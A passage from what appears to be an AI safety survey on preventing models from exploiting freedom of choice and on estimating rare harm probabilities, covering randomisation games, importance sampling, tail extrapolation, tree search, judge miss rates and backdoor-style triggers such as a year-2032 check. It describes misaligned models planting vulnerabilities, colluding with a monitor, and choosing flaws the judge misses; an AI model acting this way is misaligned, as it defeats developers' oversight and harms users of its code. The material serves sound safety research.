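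They also counted the distinct strategies in eight correct solutions per problem from each method, across 441 problems. Effective entropy gave 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 without a bonus. Higher accuracy can't account for the difference, because each method contributed the same number of correct solutions.

These results suggest that ordinary entropy is a poor measure of useful variety. But effective entropy still counts two correct solutions as diverse when they differ only in wording, such as variable names, and it treats a vulnerable program as correct if the program passes every test.

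### Letting a hash function choose

Theoretical computer science offers another way to remove the agent's freedom to choose among solutions. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The developer picks a random k-bit hash function and accepts only solutions whose hash is all zeros. About one solution in 2^k passes this test. The developer then raises k until the reward drops, at which point hardly any good solutions pass and the agent has little left to choose among. The value of k at that point also gives an estimate of how many good solutions exist.

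Finding a solution that satisfies a k-bit hash constraint takes about 2^k attempts by trial and error, which is a million at k = 20 and about 10³⁰¹ at k = 1,000. Pfau and Irving expect k to be in the thousands or higher in practice, because a model can vary the whitespace, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines. They know of no efficient algorithm for such large k. A small k leaves the model too much freedom. For example, a 20-bit hash on a program with 1,000 bits of free choice leaves 980 bits.

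### The randomisation game

Pfau and Irving propose a game in place of an entropy bonus, an idea they credit to David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad. One AI player, Alice, does the task, and another, Bob, tries to anticipate what she will do. The game has four moves:

1. Bob sees the task and chooses a classifier, E, that labels some outputs "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
2. Alice produces an output.
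3. If E does not label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If E does label it evil, Bob must produce an output with a similar score that E accepts. He wins if he succeeds, and otherwise Alice wins.

The last move prevents Bob from winning by rejecting everything. Bob can reject programs as "evil" for any feature he likes, whether or not it is harmful, so Alice can protect herself only by being unpredictable. If her programs always omit a security check, Bob can reject programs without the check and write one that includes it, without knowing why Alice omits it or even that the omission is dangerous.

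#### The equilibrium

Suppose n outputs earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and both players have unlimited computing power. At the only *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Bob picks one of the n solutions at random and rejects all the others. Alice also picks one at random and wins if the two match, which happens with probability 1/n. (The published formula can be read as rejecting one solution and accepting the rest, but the accompanying proof requires the version given here.)

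If Alice returned some solution with probability below 1/n, Bob could accept only that one and win more often. If Bob accepted some solution more often than the others, Alice could return it every time and win more often. Bob would only help Alice by accepting two or more solutions at once.

This equilibrium has the same uniform distribution as the maximum-entropy optimum, but the incentive to reach it is weak when n is large. If Alice always writes vulnerable programs, her chance of winning could fall from 1/n to zero. With 2^50 solutions, that loss is less than one in 10¹⁵, which is too small to detect in any realistic training run.

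Language models are also bad at choosing at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to a model's choices could earn between 16% and 56% more than the equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the gain was at most 14%, and for two of them it was indistinguishable from zero. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that models before alignment training come closer to true randomness in such games. A developer could give Alice a randomiser too, but a misaligned Alice could ignore it, and turning random bits into a uniformly chosen good program is much harder than using them to choose between two options.

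#### Why the bound is one half

A uniform choice is safe only if most of the top-scoring solutions are safe. Pfau and Irving start with the deliberately weak goal of keeping the probability of a bad output to at most one half. To reach it, they make the *symmetric solutions assumption*, which is that every bad output has a good output near it with similar visible reward. This would hold if every bad program were a good program with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering its score much. They leave "near" to be formalised.

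If each bad solution has its own good counterpart, at least half of the solutions are good, so a solution chosen uniformly at random is good with probability at least one half. This assumption can't give a better bound, because it allows exactly half of the solutions to be bad.

Even a bound of one half on the probability of choosing a bad solution requires each bad solution to have a different good counterpart. Suppose a secure program has ten places where a model could independently add a flaw. There are then 1,023 flawed versions, all with the same secure program as their nearby good counterpart. A uniform choice among all 1,024 versions would be vulnerable 99.9% of the time.

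Where the bound holds, it can still help against harm that accumulates across many programs. If a plan needs flaws in 20 particular programs, and each program independently has a one-half chance of being flawed, the plan has about a one in a million chance of succeeding. But a bound of one half is useless for a single program that runs a power grid.

### Restricting Bob to short prompts

The advantage Pfau and Irving hope for comes from limiting Bob's classifiers. Bob could write a short prompt, such as "this program checks whether fragments overlap". A base model would then calculate the probability of Alice's program with and without the prompt, and the program would count as evil if the prompt made it less likely. The players don't need to talk to each other, which simplifies training.

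No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so that kind of variation would not affect the game. If prompts could describe every safety-relevant property in a length that grows only logarithmically with the length of the solution, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens. For a solution of 1,000 bits, prompts of about 10 bits would give Bob roughly 1,000 classifiers to search.

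The argument then depends on the assumption that short prompts can distinguish every kind of harmful output. A flaw spread over hundreds of lines might have no short description. Alice and Bob could also collude. If they share misaligned aims, Bob can avoid the prompts that would expose Alice, and training will never explore the safer solutions.

#### Greenblatt's objection

In the discussion of *Unexploitable search*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the game could make a harmless model worse. Suppose Bob's classifiers can detect harm. If Alice always writes secure programs, Bob can reverse a classifier so that it rejects secure programs and accepts vulnerable ones. To remain unpredictable, Alice must write vulnerable programs about half the time, even if she would otherwise never have written one. Greenblatt saw no way to change the game so that it almost never encourages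 harm.

How serious this is depends on which classifiers Bob can use. Restricting them makes the game practical but can also make it more dangerous. Suppose 999 of 1,000 passing programs are secure. If Bob can single out any program, Alice chooses uniformly and returns the vulnerable one 0.1% of the time, but if he has only a security classifier and its reverse, she returns the vulnerable one half the time.

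One of the authors replied that ideal reward-proportional sampling should be good almost all the time, so always being harmless would be close to the equilibrium and Bob would gain little from reversed classifiers. Greenblatt answered that this argument relies on the maximum-entropy optimum that the smaller set of classifiers was supposed to replace.

The author then argued that safety-related prompts are a small minority of all prompts. If Alice is harmless, Bob will mostly ask for features that are unrelated to safety and rare in her outputs, such as drawing on a particular paper in a research proposal. If she has a hidden aim, Bob will favour prompts that she will find hard to satisfy while serving that aim. She can then pursue any single aim only a limited share of the time, and will struggle to pursue the same one across tasks.

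This reply works only if Alice can't easily combine the features Bob asks for. If Bob's prompts describe 1,000 mutually exclusive features and a vulnerability is one of them, Alice has to produce the vulnerability only 0.1% of the time. But if one program can have all the unrelated features at once, only Bob's prompts for and against the vulnerability are useful, and Alice has to produce it half the time again.

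#### Three levels of safety

The author went on to separate three requirements, from weakest to strongest:

- *No mode collapse.* Alice's outputs cover almost all the reasonable options, such as the experiments that would follow from sensible starting points.
- *Low correlation between side objectives.* Alice may sometimes include a vulnerability, but she can't choose vulnerabilities that all serve the same purpose.
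- *High-stakes safety.* The total probability of any harmful side objective is low.

The author expected the two weaker requirements to be manageable, because an output that satisfies many classifiers should be either hard to find or so visibly bad that the reward or an audit catches it. High-stakes safety would require far more classifiers that only harmless outputs can satisfy. The author doubted that short prompts would provide such classifiers for backdoors in code, and acknowledged that this was essentially Greenblatt's point. So even the game's proponents don't claim a useful bound for the rare catastrophic outputs that a ratio cap addresses.

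### Starting from a misaligned model

When the reference policy is misaligned, a ratio cap lets the harm continue and can prevent training from correcting it. Suppose the reference policy writes vulnerable programs 99.9% of the time. With a cap of 100, secure programs can rise from 0.1% to at most 10% of outputs, so at least 90% remain vulnerable. The randomisation game doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so in principle it could train away the preference for vulnerabilities.

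Greenblatt instead proposed using people as the reference. At points partway through the AI system's work, a person takes over and continues as effectively and safely as possible. Developers train a second model to imitate these continuations, and penalise the system's KL divergence from it. This directly penalises actions that would be very unusual for a person, which Greenblatt expected to include many forms of exploitation. He was less keen on using a base model as the reference, because it might already be scheming or, if not, might be much less capable than people. He also suggested combining several such measures, provided that each favours harmless outputs and leaves fewer solutions to choose from.

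The author at first objected that a KL penalty has the same weakness as token entropy, but withdrew the comparison after reading Greenblatt's proposal in more detail. The author was still concerned that the method would hold the system back once it surpassed human ability, and that it needs new human continuations throughout training. The author didn't want to assume that AI systems doing advanced research would be limited to human ability, or that experts would be readily available. If capable people were cheap to hire, the author could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method, depending on how many demonstrations it needs and how quickly it removes a bad initial behaviour, such as importing an insecure package in the first lines of a program.

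For rare catastrophes, Greenblatt's method also inherits the weaknesses of KL penalties and learned imitators.

### Tests of the game

No published experiment appears to have tested the randomisation game, although the forum discussion mentions early experiments on the wider topic. In its list of open problems, UK AISI asks for several kinds of evidence and notes that it knows of no prior work on them:

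- a protocol in which a red team builds models that exploit their freedom and a blue team tries to stop them
- comparisons of GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training, KL-penalised training and diversity games
- a training loop in which the blue team trains a model against an inspector's worst case while the red team repeatedly patches the inspector
- a simple benchmark that reveals exploitable search.

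The comparisons would use datasets that pair an ordinary task with a hidden adversarial objective. In its broader plan for testing alignment methods, UK AISI would let a red team with limited computing power train misaligned goals into a model. Another team would then apply the method being tested, without knowing what the red team had done, and measure how much of the bad behaviour survived.

One author of *Unexploitable search* described an experiment in which researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities and then train it on the game. The author said the result would be fairly convincing if the rate of vulnerable programs returned to its level before the imitation training, after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples the model had imitated.

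## Estimating a harm probability from samples

A ratio cap bounds the harm probability only if someone knows the base rate. The direct way to estimate it is to draw outputs from the reference policy, have a harm judge label them and count the harmful ones. For rare harms the count is usually zero, which rules out high rates but can't show that the rate is zero.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose a company tests n programs, each independently vulnerable with probability p, and finds no vulnerability. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

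p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes three million clean programs, and certifying 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra programs than lowering the target rate. At 99.9% confidence the bound is 6.9/n, so the company needs only 2.3 times as many programs.

A model has to be much safer than the target to pass such a test reliably. If its true failure rate is half the target of 10⁻⁶, it gets through three million programs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸.

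When the test finds failures, the usual tool is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. For x harmful outputs among n, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. One harmful output in 10,000 gives an interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a 220-fold range. With no harmful outputs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n, because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error on each side. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, regard the zero lower limit as the main weakness of these intervals, since well-aligned models rarely produce a harmful sample.

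The guarantee assumes that the company chose n in advance and tested one model. If it retrains after every failure and ships the first version to pass, the 5% chance of error applies to each version tested, so the overall chance of error grows. Among 20 versions that all have a true rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance that at least one passes the test of three million programs is 64%.

### When the inputs change

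A confidence interval applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose a model always writes a vulnerable program when a task involves a certain old hospital protocol, and never otherwise. If one test task in ten million involves the protocol, a test with three million tasks has a 74% chance of containing none. The test would then find no vulnerable programs and give an upper bound of 10⁻⁶, which is correct for tasks like those in the test. But a hospital supplier might need the protocol in one task in 1,000, and would then get vulnerable programs 1,000 times as often as the bound allows.

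If no task is more than C times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most C times the tested rate, by the same argument as for a ratio cap on outputs. This bound doesn't help against attackers, who can submit the same effective prompt every time.

Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users take models into new contexts. The estimate also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

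### Chance in the prompt and chance in the output

Let p(x) be the probability that prompt x leads to a harmful output, which Jones and colleagues call the *elicitation probability*. The base rate is the average of p(x) over the prompts that users send, so it depends on both how often users send each prompt and how likely the model is to produce a harmful output in response. Different methods measure different parts of this rate.

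| Method | Prompt | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output for each of many new prompts | Random | Random | Bound on the average p(x) |
| Many outputs for one prompt | Fixed | Random | Interval for that p(x) |
| Importance sampling | Fixed | Random, from an altered model | Estimate of that p(x) |
| Tree search | Fixed | Found by search | Lower bound on that p(x) |
| Extrapolation | Random | Scored by its probability, or sampled | Forecast of the largest p(x) |

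Mixing up the two sources of chance can make a test look far stronger than it is. Suppose a company draws 3,000 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and all three million are clean. This doesn't support a bound of 10⁻⁶ on the average probability of harm, because the company drew only 1,000 prompts independently. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces a vulnerable program, a sample of 1,000 prompts will include none of them 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of prompts could be of this kind.

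### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends almost all its effort on harmless outputs. *Importance sampling* draws from another distribution, called the *proposal*, under which harm is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let P be the distribution of the model under test for a fixed prompt, G the proposal, and h(y) equal to 1 if the judge labels output y harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by G(y) gives

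p(x) = Σ P(y)·h(y) = Σ G(y)·[P(y)/G(y)]·h(y).

The estimate from k draws y₁, …, y_k is therefore

(1/k)·Σ [P(y_i)/G(y_i)]·h(y_i).

Each harmful draw is multiplied by its *weight*, P(y)/G(y), which is small if the proposal G makes that output much more likely than P does. The estimate is right on average if G can produce every harmful output that P can.

Suppose a model can write a vulnerable program in two ways. Flaw A has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and flaw B a probability of 10⁻⁷, so p(x) is one in a million. A proposal writes flaw A 30% of the time and flaw B 10% of the time, which gives them weights of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶. A typical set of 1,000 draws contains 300 programs with flaw A and 100 with flaw B, and the estimate is

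(300 × 3 × 10⁻⁶ + 100 × 10⁻⁶)/1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

Its standard error is about 4% of the true value. Plain sampling would need around 560 million programs to do as well.

The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the proposal produces flaw B just as often but flaw A only once in 100,000 programs. In 99% of runs, 1,000 draws contain no flaw A, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. It looks precise because all the harmful draws have the same weight. In the remaining runs, a single program with flaw A usually raises the estimate to 90 times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but any single run is likely to be far off.

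This makes importance sampling better at showing that a risk is large than at showing that it is small. A nonnegative estimate that is right on average exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a valid 95% lower bound. For example, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ gives a 95% lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on p(x). An upper bound needs a known limit on the weights. If no harmful output has a weight above W, then P(B) ≤ W·G(B), which is the ratio-cap inequality with the two distributions exchanged, and k clean draws from the proposal give a 95% upper bound of 3W/k. However, we cannot check that W holds for harmful outputs we have not found.

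#### A less safe model as the proposal

The ideal proposal distribution would produce only harmful outputs, in proportion to their probabilities under P. Every weight would then equal p(x), so a single draw would give the exact answer. Sampling from this distribution is generally infeasible, so Angell and colleagues approximate it by making the model under test less safe. They average its internal activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, take the difference as a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction as the model generates text.

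Removing more of the direction produces more harmful outputs but also makes the weights more variable. Angell and colleagues therefore tuned how much of it to remove, along with two other settings. The first is how much of the original model's probabilities to mix in at each token. The second is how many tokens to generate before switching to the original model, after which the weight stops changing. They tuned all three on 10% of the queries and used the same proposal for every query.

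Angell and colleagues ran their main test on the five open-weight models described earlier, using the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. A small fine-tuned language model judged the answers. They compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with those from 10,000 plain samples per query. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

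These comparisons provide little evidence about much rarer harms. The StrongREJECT comparison excludes every query for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Judging by the earlier counts, this leaves only about 56 of the 313 queries for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion also inflates the reference values for rare harms. A query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ is included only if a harmful answer appears in the sample, and its reference value is then at least 10⁻⁴, which is at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are far too low to check by plain sampling. One for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which would take about 200 billion plain samples per expected harmful answer.

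#### Rarer events and longer outputs

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ that they could establish independently. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and restrains this training when the importance weights become unstable. It needs no examples of the event. They point out that Angell and colleagues' method does need harmful outputs to build and tune its proposal distribution, and that finding those can itself be a rare-event problem.

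For estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ that particular tokens appear in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. The errors were still considerable. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were on average within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth. A developer could allow for an error of that size by aiming for a rate 16 times lower. But the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the presence of a token is much easier to define than a catastrophe.

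Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because the weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio varies independently by 10% around its average, the variance of the weight over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000 times the square of its mean.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a proposal. They start many outputs, pause at intervals, and group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to become harmful, using signals such as the model's internal activations. They then copy outputs in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 half-written programs, together carrying 1% of the weight, handle memory in an unusual way. The method could replace them with 500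 copies that each carry 0.002%. If five of these copies end up vulnerable, the estimate is 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling with 1,000 programs would probably have found no vulnerable ones.

Poor grouping makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The samples also remain usable if the developer later changes the definition of harm, whereas a proposal distribution aimed at the old definition may miss outputs that are harmful under the new one. But if none of the sampled partial outputs leads to harm, the estimate is still zero.

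In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics. Their sampler repeatedly changes an output and favours versions that score higher for the rare behaviour. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it found none of them. They think this is because isolated outputs are hard to reach through small changes.

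### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A precise estimate for one prompt can be misleading about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the tested models' safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling of 100 answers per request confirmed the pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B giving at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

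Jones and colleagues use the largest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a larger deployment will be. They convert each p(x) into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p(x)),

which rises with p(x) but spreads out the values. They then assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

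A deployment of n prompts should contain about one from the top 1/n of the distribution. Setting the share of prompts that score above a given level to 1/n therefore gives the forecast score of the riskiest prompt, −(log n + b)/a, where a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. The published formula has the wrong sign for b.

The relation implies that −log p(x) for the riskiest prompt falls as a power of n. Suppose that 1% of test prompts have a p(x) above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁴. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 then lowers −log₁₀ p(x) for the riskiest prompt by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase also lowers it by a third. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have a p(x) of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, and the riskiest of a billion about 45%. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the value for the top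 0.1% were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts intended to make a model reveal a particular piece of information. They tested two Claude models and their base versions on up to 1,000 prompts, then used the results to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

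The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Larger tests reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 prompts.

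Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers every prompt once. Their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude when they tested 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 500,000 by reusing the 100,000 prompts. To test for misalignment rather than misuse, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the largest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

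For most of the misuse forecasts, p(x) was the probability of one harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. This excludes every other wording that gives the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword. Those forecasts were more accurate, but they covered only up to 10,000 prompts and left out substances for which some prompt already worked at least half the time. Importance sampling could give better estimates of p(x) for such forecasts.

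#### The assumption about the tail

The straight line is justified if the highest scores behave like those of a *Gumbel distribution*, one of three families that extreme values can follow under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls as training grows. Their plots of sampled answers often, but not always, look straight for large n.

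The assumption implies that the forecast p(x) approaches 1 as n grows, so for any behaviour there is eventually a prompt that almost always produces it. This can't be true of a model with a firm ceiling on its risk, or of one that plants vulnerabilities only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase doesn't appear in the test, it won't be in the ten riskiest prompts, and the forecast will be far too low.

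The largest extrapolations in the experiments were about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion is an extrapolation of six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such deployments, but checking this would require generating billions of prompts. They also tested only larger samples from the same distribution, not different kinds of prompts.

Angell and colleagues avoid the Gumbel assumption. They estimate the probability that at least one of n new prompts has a p(x) above τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a p(x) of at most τ. This worked well when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the 70% had another version in the 30%. The formula also gives zero probability to any new prompt being riskier than the riskiest test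 prompt, because F(τ) is 1 from that prompt's p(x) upward.

### Searching the tree of possible outputs

Nazeri and colleagues calculate probabilities directly instead of estimating them from random draws. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that partial answer. If the judge labels a partial answer harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. Adding up the probabilities of separate harmful branches therefore gives a lower bound on p(x), however much of the tree remains unexplored. This bound is certain to hold, whereas a 95% confidence interval can be wrong 5% of the time.

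The tree is too large to explore fully, so the search favours partial answers that are likely and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful examples. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

In the experiments, the search and plain sampling each had a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. Plain sampling never found a harmful answer. The table gives the range of results reported for four prompts over different temperatures and limits on the number of candidate tokens.

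| Model and prompt | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives for peaceful use | 0 to 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives for a bomb | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, breaking into Wi-Fi | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The search also found that one low-probability opening token was consistently among Phi-4's ten most likely choices, and that a harmful answer followed once the model had produced it. Developers could use such answers for further training. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which estimates probabilities from a model's activations, distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability. The tree search gives the exact probability of each failure it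 finds, but not of those it misses.

These lower bounds prove that a risk exists, but they can't prove that it is small. For Phi-4 at the highest temperature, the search and the samples together put p(x) between about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and one quarter. At the lower figure, a billion identical requests a day would produce a harmful answer about once a century, while at the upper figure one request in four would produce one. A low result may mean that the model is safe or that the search missed harmful outputs.

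The same tree could in principle give an upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the answers known to be harmless. To certify a rate of at most 10⁻⁶, the search would have to examine answers that make up 99.9999% of the probability. For a program with 50 independent and evenly balanced two-way choices, that means examining about 10¹⁵ versions.

The tree search also works less well for vulnerabilities than for dangerous facts. Once an answer reveals a secret, every continuation contains it, but a half-written program that lacks a security check may still get one later. The judge would often need the finished program, so the search couldn't count a whole branch at once.

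### What the judge misses

All of these methods measure how often the judge labels outputs harmful, which may differ from how often the outputs are harmful. Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden words as the judge for three of their four prompts. For the Wi-Fi prompt, the list included Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. One flagged answer warned that breaking into someone's network is illegal and then mentioned Scapy for "network-related tasks". The lower bound is therefore sound for the probability that an output contains a listed word, but not for the probability that it is harmful.

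False alarms are manageable if people can check them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless program in 10,000 and the true base rate is one in a million. Among three million programs, reviewers would have to check about 300 false alarms and at most about three real cases. Without that review, the estimate would settle near 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it only estimates the probability of a flag more efficiently, and that probability includes false alarms.

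Missed harm is much more expensive to find, because it is somewhere among the millions of programs that the judge passed. The base rate has two parts:

p = P(harmful and flagged) + P(harmful and missed).

If all n tests are clean, they put an upper bound of 3/n on the probability of harm that the tests would flag, but they don't bound the probability of harm that the tests would miss. The bound on p has to cover both, so increasing n can't bring it below the best available bound on missed harm.

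Suppose a judge passes all three million programs, and security experts then examine 3,000 of them at random and find no flaws. The experts' result limits the probability that a program has a flaw the judge missed to one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Adding the 10⁻⁶ limit for flaws the judge detects gives a combined bound of 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³, or about one in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. Checking another billion programs with the same judge would hardly change this bound. The experts would have to examine three million programs themselves to reduce the limit on missed flaws to 10⁻⁶, and even then the bound would cover only flaws that experts can recognise.

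A cheaper approach is to measure the judge on known failures. If it catches all of 300 planted vulnerabilities, its miss rate f is at most 1% at 95% confidence. For a given miss rate, n clean programs give

p ≤ 3/(n·(1 − f)),

so a miss rate of 1% barely matters, and one of 50% only doubles the bound. This is far better than the result of the expert audit, but it assumes that the judge catches the model's own failures as often as the planted ones. If a misaligned model chooses only flaws that the judge misses, f is 1 and the formula gives no bound at all.

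The judge is especially likely to miss harm that the reward can't detect, because developers tend to build both from the same tests, the same kinds of model and the same knowledge of what can go wrong. For example, a judge based on the public tests would have passed the vulnerable network programs that Kimi-2.6 wrote for Li and colleagues. If the judge's verdict is also part of the reward, training favours harmful outputs that the judge misses, so its miss rate rises. Any later optimisation multiplies the probability of the harm the judge misses as well as the harm it catches. With a ratio cap of 100, the experts' limit of one in 1,000 becomes 10%, even though the judge has passed three million programs.

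## Estimates from model internals and training against rare failures

Plain sampling, importance sampling and tree search all estimate the probability as zero if they never reach a harmful output. The Alignment Research Center is looking for estimates that don't depend on reaching one. It studies the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to an output, to calculate how often they could combine to cause harm.

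### Failures whose trigger nobody can find

Developers often reduce rare failures through *adversarial training*. A red team looks for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model until it no longer fails on them. This works only for failures that the red team can trigger.

In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on the centre's research, Hilton gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and does something completely different afterwards. To trigger the failure, a red team would have to write documents that pass this check. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could detect that other details don't fit.

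An estimate from the model's internals wouldn't require knowing what an input that triggers the harmful behaviour looks like. The red team doesn't know who will be president in 2032, so it fills in the name and other details of its articles at random. Suppose the network has three neurons that each respond to a different detail, and the harmful behaviour starts only when all three are active. If each is active on one article in 1,000, then 100,000 articles will activate each neuron about 100 times, but almost certainly none will activate all three. Someone who can see how the neurons combine can multiply the three rates to get one in a billion.

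That figure assumes that the three neurons activate independently, and it applies only to the randomised articles. In 2032, ordinary newspapers would activate all three every time. Hilton plans to use such estimates to select models without the trigger, and a rough figure may be enough for that. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses them deliberately should take them far more often, even if still very rarely.

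Some triggers are impossible to find in practice. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can estimate that hash's probability as 2^−256 by treating the bits as random.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

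Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on a much simpler problem, predicting how often a small language model will output a particular token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random input and outputs the token with the highest logit. The rare event is the model outputting a chosen token, such as "tree".

The inputs came from eight formally specified distributions that each draw every token independently. They include hexadecimal strings, Python code that ends with a colon, English words, and a template that asks for words beginning with given letters. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

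For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token appeared. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range if there were fewer. Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 times, so few that plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

They scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

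p/e − log(p/e) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on more common ones. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton turned zeros into small positive numbers by fitting a simple curve to each method's estimates, using the true probabilities of the other tokens.

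Two of the four methods use importance sampling, this time over inputs:

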